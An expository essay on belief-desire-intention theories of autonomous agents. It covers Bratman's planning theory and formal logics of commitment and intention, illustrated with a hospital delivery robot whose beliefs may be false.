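# Goals and commitments in autonomous agents that may be wrong about the world

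## Intentions, plans and the ways an agent's model can be wrong

An autonomous agent is a person, robot or program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Most goals take time to reach, so the agent has to keep pursuing a goal through distractions and minor setbacks, but drop it if it rests on a mistake. Philosophers of action and computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, largely in a shared vocabulary of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The theory is straightforward for an agent whose beliefs are true, but real agents have some false beliefs, and these cause much of the difficulty.

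### A robot with an errand

Suppose a hospital robot must take medicine from the pharmacy on the ground floor to ward 3, upstairs, by noon, using the lift.

The robot's beliefs are whatever it takes to be true, for example that the pharmacy is open, that the lift is running, or that ward 3 is at the end of a certain corridor. They include beliefs about what its actions do, such as that pressing the call button brings the lift. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, defines beliefs as the agent's "possibly partial, possibly inaccurate" view of its environment.

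A desire is a state of affairs the agent is drawn to. The robot has several, including medicine in ward 3 by noon and a full battery, and it may not have time for both. An agent can rationally have desires that conflict. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of a person who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, knowing that there is no way to do both. He uses this case to distinguish desires from intentions, because the person would be making a mistake only if they *intended* to do both.

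Goals are desires the agent has chosen to pursue, and most formal theories require that they be consistent with one another and that the agent believe they are achievable. The robot chooses to make the delivery and postpones recharging its battery. It has an intention once it has decided to fetch the medicine and ride the lift, and will do so unless it reconsiders. Commitment is the persistence of that intention over time, and logicians define it by when the agent may drop the intention.

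### What intentions do

*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) developed the planning theory of intention, which explains why an agent with limited time should form intentions rather than work out the best next move at every moment. A later summary, *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992), gives two reasons for deciding early. Deliberation uses up time and other resources, so an agent that decides in advance can still act well when it has no time to think. Deciding early also lets other people, and the agent's own later self, count on what it will do, as when the pharmacist has the medicine ready because the robot is due.

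In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent and took the point about time further. The world keeps changing while the agent thinks, so if it deliberates for too long, it can reach an excellent answer to a situation that no longer exists.

On this theory, intentions are parts of plans, and plans are nearly always partial. A plan may cover some hours of the day and leave others blank, or fix an end and leave the means for later. The robot has decided to take the lift and reach ward 3 by noon, but it hasn't decided which side of the corridor to drive on. Bratman and his co-authors defend this partiality by pointing out that agents have limited knowledge and computing power. Detailed plans for the far future are often wasted work.

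A partial plan then shapes the agent's remaining reasoning. Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He must work out how to get to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. That leaves a cab and a bus, which he could take after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for those two. The robot reasons in the same way. Because it intends to make the delivery, it must work out how to get upstairs, and it immediately rules out a request to tow laundry until half past twelve because that clashes with the delivery. Most of the saving in computation comes from not evaluating such options, though the 1988 design also includes an override that lets the robot consider a conflicting option if it is important enough.

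Plans also give an agent premises to reason from. The agent can normally assume that it will do what it plans, so the robot can schedule its next job to start from ward 3. When the time comes to act, the intention normally controls what the agent does, without a fresh decision.

For this to work, a set of intentions has to meet two norms. One is consistency, which Bratman defined in two strengths in 1984. Intentions are weakly consistent if they fit together into a single plan that the agent could carry out. They are strongly consistent, relative to the agent's beliefs, if the agent could carry out the whole plan in a world where those beliefs are true. His theory requires strong consistency. Whether plans conflict can depend on how detailed they are. Bratman and colleagues note that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily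 with a plan to buy the book, since one could use a credit card.

The other norm is means-end coherence. An agent that intends an end, and believes that some means is necessary to it, must also intend the means, though not necessarily right away. The robot can wait until it gets upstairs to choose a side of the corridor, but it must decide before it reaches the lift whether to collect the medicine first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman came to read the norm as a ban on intending the end and believing the means necessary while failing to intend the means. An agent can comply by intending the means or by giving up the end, and the second option matters a good deal when a robot's only remaining means is a bad one.

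Both norms test whether an agent's intentions fit its beliefs, not whether they fit the world. A robot that is sure the lift works and intends to ride it meets both norms even if the lift is broken.

Bratman originally defended the norms on practical grounds, arguing that agents who respect them get more of what they rationally want in the long run. Some philosophers reject the norms altogether and hold that there are only the reasons for acting one way or another. Bratman himself supplied an awkward case, in which someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and earns a reward for hitting the target in either. The games are linked so that hitting both is impossible, and the player knows this. Trying for both targets is sensible, since each is hard to hit, but intending to hit both would break the norm of consistency. Bratman concludes that the player intends only to *try* for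 each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that are almost intentions. One could instead treat consistency as a norm that allows exceptions. Similarly, if the hospital had two lifts, the robot might call both and ride whichever came first. A program that recorded each call as an intention to ride that lift would then raise a false alarm about inconsistency.

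### Whether intentions are anything besides beliefs and desires

The planning theory treats intention as a distinct mental state. A long line of philosophers disagree, and think that an intention is just a desire and a belief related in the right way.

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, gives a precise version, on which an agent intends an outcome if it meets three conditions. It desires the outcome. It believes that a certain situation will arise and that a certain behaviour in that situation would make the outcome more likely. If it came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would set off the behaviour without further practical reasoning. If we grant the robot desires and beliefs at all, it meets these conditions. It wants the medicine upstairs, believes that it will reach the lift and that riding the lift will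 help, and will roll in when the doors open.

Sinhababu then takes up the features that Bratman thought such accounts could not explain. Desires paired with beliefs about means already control conduct, since desires motivate action. They also prompt further reasoning, because a desire draws attention to whatever would help satisfy it. People do not constantly reconsider most of their mental states, so the fact that they leave intentions alone needs no special explanation. Sinhababu explains separately why one intention keeps out rival intentions, by appealing to beliefs about the future. Someone who believes that he will be in the library at noon, for example, cannot seriously plan to be elsewhere then. The account also covers cases where people waver without learning anything new, because desires can grow stronger when their objects are in view.

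This is a serious rival as a theory of human psychology, but a much weaker objection to building agents with separate intentions. Sinhababu claims only to describe how intentions work in human beings, and accepts that people could build artificial agents whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani argues on the designer's behalf that whatever intentions are made of, they plausibly play a different role in the architecture from mere desires, and that this difference is enough to justify singling them out. Cariani acknowledges that this leaves the philosophical question open.

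The choice affects what happens when an agent discovers that it was wrong. On Sinhababu's account, an intention depends on a belief about means, so if the agent loses that belief and no other replaces it, the intention lapses automatically. A program that stores intentions in a separate list lacks this safeguard. The robot can learn that the lift is broken and still have "ride the lift" on its list, unless the designer has linked the list to the robot's beliefs.

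### Reopening a question and changing the answer

That connection involves two separate questions, which Cariani calls the reconsideration question and the revision question. The first is when an agent should treat a settled intention as unsettled again. The second arises if the agent then changes its mind, and is about what else must change so that everything fits together.

His example is a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical, with train tickets and a hotel already booked. Then a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington on the same dates. The traveller may reconsider the trip and still decide to go to New York, which is reconsideration without revision. If the traveller chooses the concert instead, they must also give up the hotel and the train tickets.

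An agent may reconsider an intention because it has new options, changed desires or new beliefs. Most new beliefs give it only some reason to reconsider, and how readily it should do so is disputed. But an agent cannot rationally intend to do something it believes it cannot do, so on Bratman's account it must reconsider when it comes to believe that it cannot do what it intends. The robot that reads "out of service" on the lift door must therefore reconsider its intention to take the lift. It does not yet have to reconsider its intention to have the medicine delivered, because a porter could carry it up.

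Correcting one belief can change an agent's desires, intentions and plans. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) presents a scheme for recording an agent's mental states and how they change. It gives the example of a student who believes he has passed all his exams and is then notified that he failed one. He revises that belief, and graduating on time now looks less feasible. He forms a desire to retake the exam and intentions to register and prepare for it, and he replaces his old plan with one that includes extra study. The scheme keeps a record of the old belief and when he held it, so that someone can later reconstruct why he planned as he did.

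### Four kinds of model error

The student's case is easy because he had a single false belief and learned from a notice exactly which one it was. A model error is any mismatch between the world and the agent's representation of it, and many such errors are harder to notice. In *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich lists what AI systems must withstand. He separates errors in the formulation of the problem from errors in the models that people write or machines learn, and both from sensor failures and changes in the world. For the robot, it helps to distinguish four cases by the attitude that each one corrupts.

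The simplest error is a false fact. The robot believes that the lift is in service when it is out of service. Its intention to ride the lift is faulty only because it rests on this false belief about the present state of the world. One good observation can correct the belief, but consistency checks alone cannot. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* describes a belief revision function that keeps new percepts from logically conflicting with what the agent already believes, but beliefs can be consistent and still be false. The opposite mistake is harder to catch. Suppose the hospital has a working goods lift that the robot believes is locked. Because the robot screens out options that clash with its beliefs or its plans, it rejects that route before deliberation starts, so it never tries the lift and may never discover the mistake.

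The robot may instead be wrong about what an action does. It might believe that calling the lift works 95 times in 100 when the true figure is 60. This too is a corrupted belief, but it belongs to the plan library, the stock of ready-made plans from which the program selects. Bratman and his co-authors suggest viewing the library as a subset of the agent's beliefs, those about which actions achieve which effects under which conditions. No single observation refutes a belief of this kind. One failed call is possible under either figure, though it is eight times more likely under the lower one (40 per cent against 5). After three failures in a row the ratio is 512 to one, if the calls are independent. Until the robot has such evidence, and a program that compares the two figures, it may go on allowing time for only one call and preparing no fallback, which is consistent with its beliefs.

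Now suppose that the ward has moved to an annexe and the robot's map has no place for an annexe. The fault lies in the range of things the robot can believe, so it is hard to point to one false belief that it could swap for the true one. Its goal is faulty too, since "ward 3" in the goal still refers to the old room. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) contrasts known unknowns, the uncertainties a system can reason about explicitly, with unknown unknowns, which its models do not capture at all. The annexe is an unknown unknown for the robot. Statisticians would say that the robot has a misspecified model, meaning that its set of hypotheses does not contain the truth, so no amount of data can lead the robot to it. On finding a storeroom where the beds should be, the robot might conclude that its camera is faulty or that it took a wrong turn, and further evidence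 would only move it from one false explanation to another. A more complete map would fix this case but not the general problem. In slides for a conference talk, Dietterich (2017) states that modelling everything is neither possible nor desirable.

Finally, the order may name the wrong medicine. The lift and call button work as expected and the map is right, but at ten to twelve the robot hands over something the patient should not have. This error corrupts the goal. The robot still satisfies both norms on intentions, because its plan is consistent and every means is in place, and by its own measure the errand has succeeded. Whether the robot could discover the mistake depends on how the designer defined the goal. If the goal is to deliver the medicine named in the order, the robot has no false belief to correct, and better sensors will not help. If the goal is to bring what the doctor prescribed,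 and the order is only evidence of that, the robot has a false belief that it could check against the prescription.

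## How logics of intention define a commitment

The planning theory explains why intentions should be stable, but a designer also needs to know exactly when an agent may drop one. Two formal theories from around 1990 define this. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built intention out of belief, goals and time, so that persistence is part of its definition. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intention as an attitude in its own right and wrote separate axioms for how long it lasts. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a thesis on Cohen and Levesque's theory, describes that theory as a specification for artificial agents, not a logic in which they should reason. Engineers use its formulas to state how the robot should behave, and the robot need not store them.

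### Beliefs and goals as sets of worlds

A possible world is a complete way that things might be. Suppose the robot has settled every question about its errand except whether the lift is running. Two worlds fit its beliefs, one with a running lift and one with a stopped lift, and logicians call these its belief-accessible worlds. An agent believes a statement if the statement is true in all of its belief-accessible worlds. The robot believes that the pharmacy is open, because that is true in both worlds, but it believes neither that the lift is running nor that the lift has stopped. When it reads "out of service" on the lift door, it discards the world with the running lift and then believes that the lift has stopped.

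The actual world may not be in the set. If a technician repaired the lift and forgot to remove the sign, the robot has discarded the true world and kept a false one. The semantics can therefore represent an agent that is wrong, and both theories treat the truth of an agent's beliefs as an extra assumption, added for proofs that the agent succeeds. They do assume that its beliefs are consistent and that it is always right about what it does and does not believe. Because logical truths hold in every world, the agent also believes all of them, along with everything that follows from its other beliefs. No agent with limited time to think can believe all this, a problem logicians call logical omniscience.

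Goals are defined in the same way. Another set of worlds, the goal-accessible worlds, contains the futures the agent has chosen, and a goal is whatever is true in all of them. The two theories differ on what a world is and how the goal worlds relate to the belief worlds.

### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque treat a world as a timeline, a sequence of events with no branches. They require every goal-accessible timeline to be belief-accessible too. This condition, which they call realism, stops an agent from choosing a future that it considers impossible.

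On this basis they define a persistent goal. Write □p for "p is true from now on" and LATER p for "p is false now but will be true at some later time". In Creel's restatement, with the agent's name left out, the definition is:

P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p))

In words, the agent has chosen that p will be true later, believes that p is false now, and will keep the goal at least until it believes that p is true or never will be. If p is "the medicine is in ward 3", the robot may give up the goal once it believes that the medicine is there or never will be.

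The agent can drop its goal when it believes the goal has been achieved or believes it has become impossible, and either belief may be false. A robot that leaves the medicine in the wrong room, believing it to be ward 3, has met the condition for stopping. So has a robot that wrongly concludes that the ward has closed for good. Creel points out that the agent may also be wrong about its own commitments, because the BEFORE clause concerns what the agent will in fact do, and the agent need not be aware of that.

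An intention to perform an action is a persistent goal to have done the action immediately after believing that one was about to do it. If a porter shoves the robot into the lift while it is waiting for something else, the robot has not carried out an intention to enter the lift.

An intention to bring about a state of affairs needs a more complicated condition. The agent must have believed beforehand that something it could do would bring the state about, and the events that actually bring it about must be compatible with what the agent had chosen. Cohen and Levesque want this condition to handle a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man sets out to kill his uncle, becomes so agitated on the drive that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not do what he intended, because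 the crash was not part of any future he had chosen.

### Commitments that depend on a reason

Suppose the patient goes home at eleven. The medicine is not in ward 3, and the robot could still take it there, so a persistent goal as defined above obliges the robot to carry on. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call such an agent fanatically committed. They give a version that is relative to a reason q, with ◇p for "p is true now or at some later time":

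PGOAL(p, q) = BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q), GOAL(◇p))

The agent now keeps the goal until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false. If q is "the doctor's order stands", the robot may stop when it learns that the doctor has cancelled the order.

The main use of q is to tie means to ends. The robot can be committed to riding the lift relative to having the goal of getting the medicine upstairs. If a nurse carries the medicine up, the robot drops that goal once it learns of the delivery. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents know their own goals, so the robot immediately believes that its reason for riding the lift is gone. In the Cohen-Levesque framework, the designer has to write this dependence into the commitment; without q, the robot still wants to ride the lift after the medicine has arrived.

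### Goals that agents share

The same definitions, with some changes, cover agents that work together. Levesque and colleagues begin with two drivers in a convoy, where A leads B until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends to do his part and both know this about each other. If A realises that he does not know where B lives, he must give up his intention to lead, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. Even if the drivers are considerate, B may pull over because of engine trouble, and A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

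The definition does not work for a pair of agents if we simply treat them as a single agent and replace belief with mutual belief (both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on). It would then require the two to share the goal until they mutually believed that it was achieved or impossible. But if A privately discovers that the goal is impossible, A must drop it, so the two stop sharing the goal while B still knows nothing of the discovery.

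Levesque and colleagues say that an agent has a weak goal of p in any of three situations: it does not believe p and has p as an ordinary goal; it believes that p is true and has the goal of making this mutually believed; or it believes that p will never be true and has the goal of making that mutually believed. Two agents have a joint persistent goal of p, relative to q, when they meet two conditions. First, they mutually believe that p is false and that each of them has p as a goal. Second, each continues to have at least a weak goal of p, and they continue to mutually believe this, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

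The duty to tell a partner then follows as a theorem. Suppose the robot must take the medicine up in the lift to a porter on the upper floor. When the robot reads the "out of service" sign and concludes that the plan is impossible, it drops the goal, and the joint commitment ends. The robot now has a persistent goal of making the failure mutually believed, so it must contact the porter, who would otherwise wait by the lift doors. Success creates the same duty, which the three computer scientists connect with contracts, where a contractor must be prepared to show that the work is done.

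The proof needs a condition that the robot keeps believing the goal is impossible, and the theory assumes for simplicity that partners can always reach the mutual belief they need. Both assumptions are strong in a hospital with patchy wireless coverage and out-of-date signs. If the lift is running, the robot fulfils its duty by passing its false belief on to the porter. The list of cases also omits a partner who learns privately that the reason q has lapsed. Lecture slides by Stone cover this case with a version of the weak goal that also requires a partner who thinks the goal irrelevant to make that known.

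### Trees of possible futures

In Rao and Georgeff's theory, intention has its own set of accessible worlds, alongside those for belief and goals. Each world is a tree with one past and a branching future, instead of a single timeline. The branches from the robot's present moment represent its choices, such as calling the lift or asking a porter. Separate trees represent what the robot doesn't know, so there may be one in which the lift runs and another in which it is dead. Timelines don't distinguish in this way between a future the robot could choose and one it merely cannot rule out. A decision tree can be converted to this form by making each branch at a chance node a separate world and keeping the branches at decision nodes within a world.

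The trees also mark whether each event succeeded or failed. A thief who robs a bank, a thief who tries and fails, and a thief who never tries leave the world in three different states, and Rao and Georgeff want the logic to distinguish them. They use two operators to describe paths through a tree. A statement is *optional* if it is true of at least one path from the present, and *inevitable* if it is true of all of them. For example, "optional ◇delivered" means that some course of events leads to the delivery.

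A sub-world is a tree with some branches removed and nothing else changed. The robot can form a goal world from the tree in which the lift runs by removing every branch on which the medicine fails to reach ward 3 by noon. It can then form an intention world by keeping only the remaining branches that use the lift. Rao and Georgeff require every belief-accessible world to have a goal-accessible sub-world, and call this strong realism. A parallel condition requires every goal-accessible world to have an intention-accessible sub-world.

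Strong realism is demanding because every belief world must have a branch on which the goal is achieved. Suppose the robot thinks the lift may not be working and knows no other way up. Then one of its belief worlds has no branch on which the medicine arrives, so the robot cannot have the delivery as a goal. On Cohen and Levesque's timelines, the robot could have this goal if the medicine arrived in at least one future it believes possible.

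Three axioms express these links and connect intention to action. In AI1 and AI2, α stands for an "O-formula", roughly a statement that some kind of path exists. More exactly, an O-formula contains no positive occurrence of *inevitable* outside the operators for belief, goal and intention.

AI1: GOAL(α) → BEL(α)

AI2: INTEND(α) → GOAL(α)

AI3: INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)

Under AI1, if a robot has the goal that there be a way to deliver the medicine, it believes that there is one, though it need not believe that it will ever complete the delivery. Under AI2, any option an agent intends is also one of its goals. AI3 covers single basic actions, such as pressing the call button. If the robot intends to do one now, it does it. Here "does" includes trying and failing, because the environment determines whether the action succeeds.

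### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff offer three alternative axioms for how long an intention lasts, one for each commitment strategy, since the axioms above leave this open. All three apply to an agent that intends φ to come about on every path that remains in its intention worlds. The symbol U means "until", but it allows the state before it to last forever.

AI9a (blind): INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ))

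AI9b (single-minded): INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)))

AI9c (open-minded): INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)))

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent keeps its intention until it believes it has achieved it or no longer believes the intention is an option. An open-minded agent keeps its intention until it believes it has achieved it or no longer has it as a goal.

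Let φ be "the robot has delivered the medicine by lift", and suppose the robot comes to believe that the lift will never run again. A blindly committed robot keeps waiting at the doors because it does not believe that it has made the delivery. A single-minded robot drops the intention and can look for a porter. An open-minded robot does the same, although its axiom mentions only goals, because AI1 prevents it from having a goal that it no longer believes is an option. A belief that the lift is only temporarily out of order might not change any of these robots' intentions. The delivery remains an option as long as every belief world contains a branch on which a technician repairs the lift, unless the designer has written the noon deadline into φ.

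Now suppose the lift works, but the doctor cancels the order and the robot loses the goal of delivering. The blindly committed robot takes the medicine up anyway. So does the single-minded robot, because the delivery is still possible and its axiom gives it no other reason to stop. Only the open-minded robot turns back. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixture that suits many errands, in which the agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It may change its ends, but it does not reconsider a means once it has chosen one.

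These results treat the axioms as rules for a program. In the logic itself, AI1 and AI2 also hold at every moment, and together they imply that an agent believes that whatever it intends is an option. If a blind robot believed the lift was dead, AI9a would require it to keep its intention, but AI1 and AI2 would not allow it to have that intention. The full set of axioms therefore rules out such a robot and allows only a blind robot that keeps believing the lift works until it believes it has made the delivery. Similarly, a single-minded robot cannot lose the goal while it still believes the delivery is an option. Blind commitment in this logic limits what the agent can learn as well as what it does, so it is a poor fit for an agent that needs to find out that it was wrong.

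Single-minded and fanatical commitment also differ when the agent is in doubt, although Rao and Georgeff say that the two correspond when the agent's beliefs are true. A robot that hears grinding in the lift shaft may think that the lift could be permanently broken. One of its belief worlds then has no branch in which it delivers by lift, so it no longer believes that this is an option. A single-minded robot gives up the intention at that point, while a fanatically committed one has to carry on until it believes that the delivery will never happen.

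### The dentist and the pain

A logic of intention should let an agent foresee a side effect without intending it. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may believe that the drilling will hurt, but she does not intend the pain. If she did, and the anaesthetic worked, she would have to find another way to be hurt, because an agent looks for means to whatever it intends. Similarly, the robot should be able to intend a trip upstairs and foresee that it will drain the battery, without intending the drain.

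Under Cohen and Levesque's realism, a patient whose goal is to get a filling, and who believes that it will hurt, also has the pain as a goal. Her goal timelines are all among the timelines she believes possible, and on every one of those a filling brings pain. All her goal timelines contain a filling, so they all contain pain, and whatever is true on every goal timeline is a goal. More generally, BEL(p) → GOAL(p) is valid in their logic, so an agent that believes the sun will rise has sunrise as a goal.

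They limit the problem by defining intention through *persistent* goals, which an agent drops only when she believes they have been achieved or never will be. Suppose the patient hears of a painless drill. She still wants the filling but no longer expects it to hurt, so the pain disappears from her goal timelines. She believes neither that she has felt the pain nor that she never will, so it was never a persistent goal. The pain can also disappear from her goals without either belief if the only dentist retires and she gives up on the filling. Creel therefore lists as invalid the inference that an agent with a persistent goal also has its believed consequences as persistent goals, even if the agent never stops believing in the connection.

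But if the appointment goes as planned, she expects the pain from the day she decides until she feels it, and the pain satisfies every clause of the definition. Rao and Georgeff object that the theory avoids the side-effect problem only through changes in an agent's attitudes over time, not through the relation between belief and goal, so an agent that always expects the side effect still has the problem, except in trivial cases.

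Strong realism removes it by requiring only that every belief world have a sub-world among the goal worlds. There may also be goal worlds that correspond to no belief world. Suppose the patient has one belief world, in which every path with a filling includes pain. Pruning it to the paths with a filling gives a goal world that contains pain. Suppose there is also a goal world in which she has the filling and no pain. She has the filling in both goal worlds, so it is a goal, but the pain occurs in only one, so it is not a goal even if she never stops expecting it. She can still act on her belief about the pain, for instance by taking a strong painkiller with her.

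A drawback of this solution is that it adds a world she considers impossible, and Cohen and Levesque's realism was meant to exclude such worlds. AI1 still prevents her from adopting a goal she believes she cannot reach. The axioms also permit the extra world but do not require it, so an agent whose only goal world is the painful one still has pain as a goal. Goals also remain closed under logical consequence, so anyone who intends to deliver medicine and water also intends to deliver water.

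### Singh's objections and a repair

Munindar Singh published a critique of the Cohen-Levesque theory in 1992. According to Creel, who quotes cases from the critique at length, Singh showed that the theory contains logical inconsistencies and permits absurd scenarios.

In one example, Singh has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never comes to believe that Kohl will not get there, and he is never mistaken when he believes that Kohl is there. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent pursues a goal forever, so Singh must eventually drop this one. In his case, the theory allows this only once he believes that Kohl is on the summit, and that belief must be true. By one of the theory's theorems on eventual success, Kohl will therefore stand on Everest, though neither man has tried to get him there and Kohl has never heard of the goal.

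Another objection concerns repeated actions. The robot presses the call button, nothing happens, and it wants to press again at once. The theory defines an intention as a persistent goal, so the robot must believe that what it intends is not currently true. But the goal in this case is to have just pressed the button knowingly, and the robot knows it has done that. The theory therefore does not allow the second press to be intentional.

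Singh's remaining case is a cafeteria worker with one order for tea and one for coffee. Filling either order starts with picking up a cup. He picks one up before deciding what to pour, since that depends on which brew is ready and which pot he can reach. To carry out an intention in Cohen and Levesque's sense, he must have believed before he started that he was about to perform the whole sequence, from cup to table. He didn't believe this about either drink, so under their definition he serves neither intentionally. The definition therefore excludes an ordinary way of acting on a partial plan, though Bratman held that plans are nearly always partial. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh also objects to the underlying definition of commitment, arguing that a rigorous theory must relate commitment to the rationality of limited agents.

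In 2007 Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a paper with the same title as the thesis, proposed a repair. Their main idea is that agents intend actions for the sake of some outcome. A lumberjack who swings twice at a tree does not intend the same cut twice, because the second has to go deeper. The logic does not allow formulas to range over outcomes directly, so they add variables that stand for sets of timelines, and a new operator, written s¿, that tests whether the current timeline belongs to the set s. They then define a weak and a strong form of intention:

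Weak: there is an s such that P-GOAL(DONE(a; s¿))

Strong: there is an s such that P-GOAL(DONE(a; s¿)) ∧ BEL(HAPPENS(a; s¿))

An agent weakly intends an action if it is committed to having done it with some expected outcome. It strongly intends the action if it also believes that it is about to do it and that the outcome will follow. Parallel definitions cover states of affairs. The cafeteria worker can weakly intend to serve both drinks, and forms a strong intention when he is about to pour one of them. For the Everest case, Creel and colleagues also assume "no infinite deferral", which means that an agent with a persistent goal that it does not abandon as impossible must at some point strongly intend to achieve it. Singh would therefore have to believe at some point that his own action was about to put Kohl on the summit.

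The formal treatment of repeated actions does not match the idea behind it. A timeline is a whole history, so it belongs to the set s at every moment or at none. Just after the robot has pressed the button, a persistent goal of pressing it with outcome s requires a timeline on which "has just pressed, with outcome s" is false now and true later. Because the robot has just pressed, the statement is false now only if the timeline is outside s, but it can be true later only if the timeline is inside s. The robot therefore still cannot intend a second press. Letting s contain pairs of a timeline and a moment would remove this obstacle.

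Creel and colleagues acknowledge that logical omniscience remains, along with a trace of the side-effect problem, and that their agents avoid intending side effects "for the wrong reasons". Strong intention also suits only an agent that is certain its actions will work, since the agent must believe that the outcome will follow. A robot that expects the call button to work 95 times in 100 allows for a future in which the lift does not come, so it never strongly intends to bring the lift by pressing the button.

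## What the success theorems assume, and what false beliefs do to them

Rao and Georgeff used their commitment axioms to prove theorems about when an agent achieves what it intends. The first theorem guarantees only that a committed agent will come to believe it has succeeded. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they had to assume that its beliefs are true. The proofs also rely on several other idealisations.

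### Believing that one has succeeded

Let φ be "the medicine is in ward 3", and suppose the robot is blindly committed, so that it keeps its intention until it believes φ. On any path into the future, the blind commitment axiom, AI9a, requires that it either come to believe φ or never stop intending. An axiom called "no infinite deferral" removes the endless paths:

AI8: INTEND(φ) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ)

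Whatever an agent intends, it will at some point stop intending, whichever path the future takes. Since AI9a lets the robot stop only if it believes φ, it must come to believe φ on every path:

Theorem 1(a): INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable ◇BEL(φ)

The proof never uses the actual position of the medicine. If the lift has broken down for good and nobody else will carry the medicine up, AI8 still requires the robot to stop intending to deliver it, and AI9a still allows this only if the robot believes it has delivered it. The axioms therefore require the robot to end up believing, falsely, that it has delivered the medicine.

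A single-minded robot can also stop when it no longer believes that the delivery is an option, so its version of the theorem needs an extra premise:

Theorem 1(b): INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) ∧ inevitable(BEL(optional ◇φ) U BEL(φ)) → inevitable ◇BEL(φ)

The premise assumes that the robot keeps believing it can deliver until it believes it has delivered, so that second belief is the only thing that can make it stop. Theorem 1(c), for open-minded agents, has the same form, except that the agent must keep the delivery as a goal.

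Actual success requires one more axiom:

AI10: BEL(φ) → φ

Rao and Georgeff call an agent that satisfies AI10 competent. If the robot will come to believe that the medicine is in ward 3, and its beliefs are true, then the medicine will be in ward 3. Theorem 2 proves this for all three commitment strategies, under the same conditions as Theorem 1. For the blind robot with the dead lift, the axioms now contradict the story, because they imply that the medicine arrives. Together with the other axioms, AI10 excludes every world in which the delivery fails, even though it looks like an assumption about the robot's mind.

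Rao and Georgeff concede that real agents often cannot satisfy AI10, since it covers beliefs about whether they will realise their intentions. They suggest restricting it to beliefs about the present or about basic actions. Restricting it to the present is enough for the robot's errand, because the proof uses AI10 only once, when the robot believes that the medicine is now in ward 3. The proof would still hold if the robot were wrong about whether the lift will run tomorrow.

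### Beliefs that survive each action

Rao and Georgeff were not satisfied with these theorems. None of the proofs uses AI3, the axiom that an agent performs the basic actions it intends, so the theorems hold whether or not the robot acts on its intentions. The extra premises in 1(b) and 1(c) also concern what the agent will keep believing or wanting, and the agent cannot enforce them.

Theorem 3 replaces the premise in 1(b) with two conditions on how the robot acts. At every moment it intends some basic action x, and its beliefs survive that action. With ○ for "at the next moment", the survival condition is:

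BEL(optional ○(done(x) ∧ ψ)) → optional ○BEL(done(x) ∧ ψ)

In words, if the robot believes that ψ can hold once it has done x, then after doing x it believes ψ. In the theorem, ψ is the claim that the delivery can still come about. The robot believes at the outset that it can deliver, since agents believe that whatever they intend is an option. It intends to press the call button and believes that it can still deliver afterwards, so after pressing the button it still believes that it can deliver. The same holds for every later step, so the robot keeps this belief until it believes it has delivered. This is the premise of Theorem 1(b), which supplies the rest of the proof. With AI10 added, the robot actually delivers.

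The formula is slightly too weak for this argument. It requires the belief to survive at least one outcome of the action, but the theorem covers every path, including those where pressing the button fails. A robot that loses the belief only after a failed press satisfies the formula and may still give up. The explanation that accompanies the formula fixes this, because it requires the agent to hold the belief after acting, whatever the outcome.

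Rao and Georgeff think it reasonable to expect beliefs to survive "in a world free of surprises", and describe the condition as not forgetting. But an agent can lose a belief because it has learned something. When the robot presses the button and sees the "out of service" sign, it stops believing that it can deliver by lift, and so violates the condition without forgetting anything. A robot that satisfies the condition throughout cannot discover halfway through the errand that the errand has become impossible.

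In *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, Singh objects to deriving success from persistence, writing that "fanaticism is no cure for incompetence." He is criticising Cohen and Levesque, whose success theorem requires an agent to recognise the condition it wants to bring about but not to know how to do so. He calls Rao and Georgeff's result equally unsatisfactory. His own theorem adds know-how. If an agent has a strategy that would achieve some result, knows how to carry it out and acts on it, the result follows. The theorem does not guarantee that a man who intends to swim across a river will succeed if he walks away from the bank, or if the only way he knows how to cross is by a bridge.

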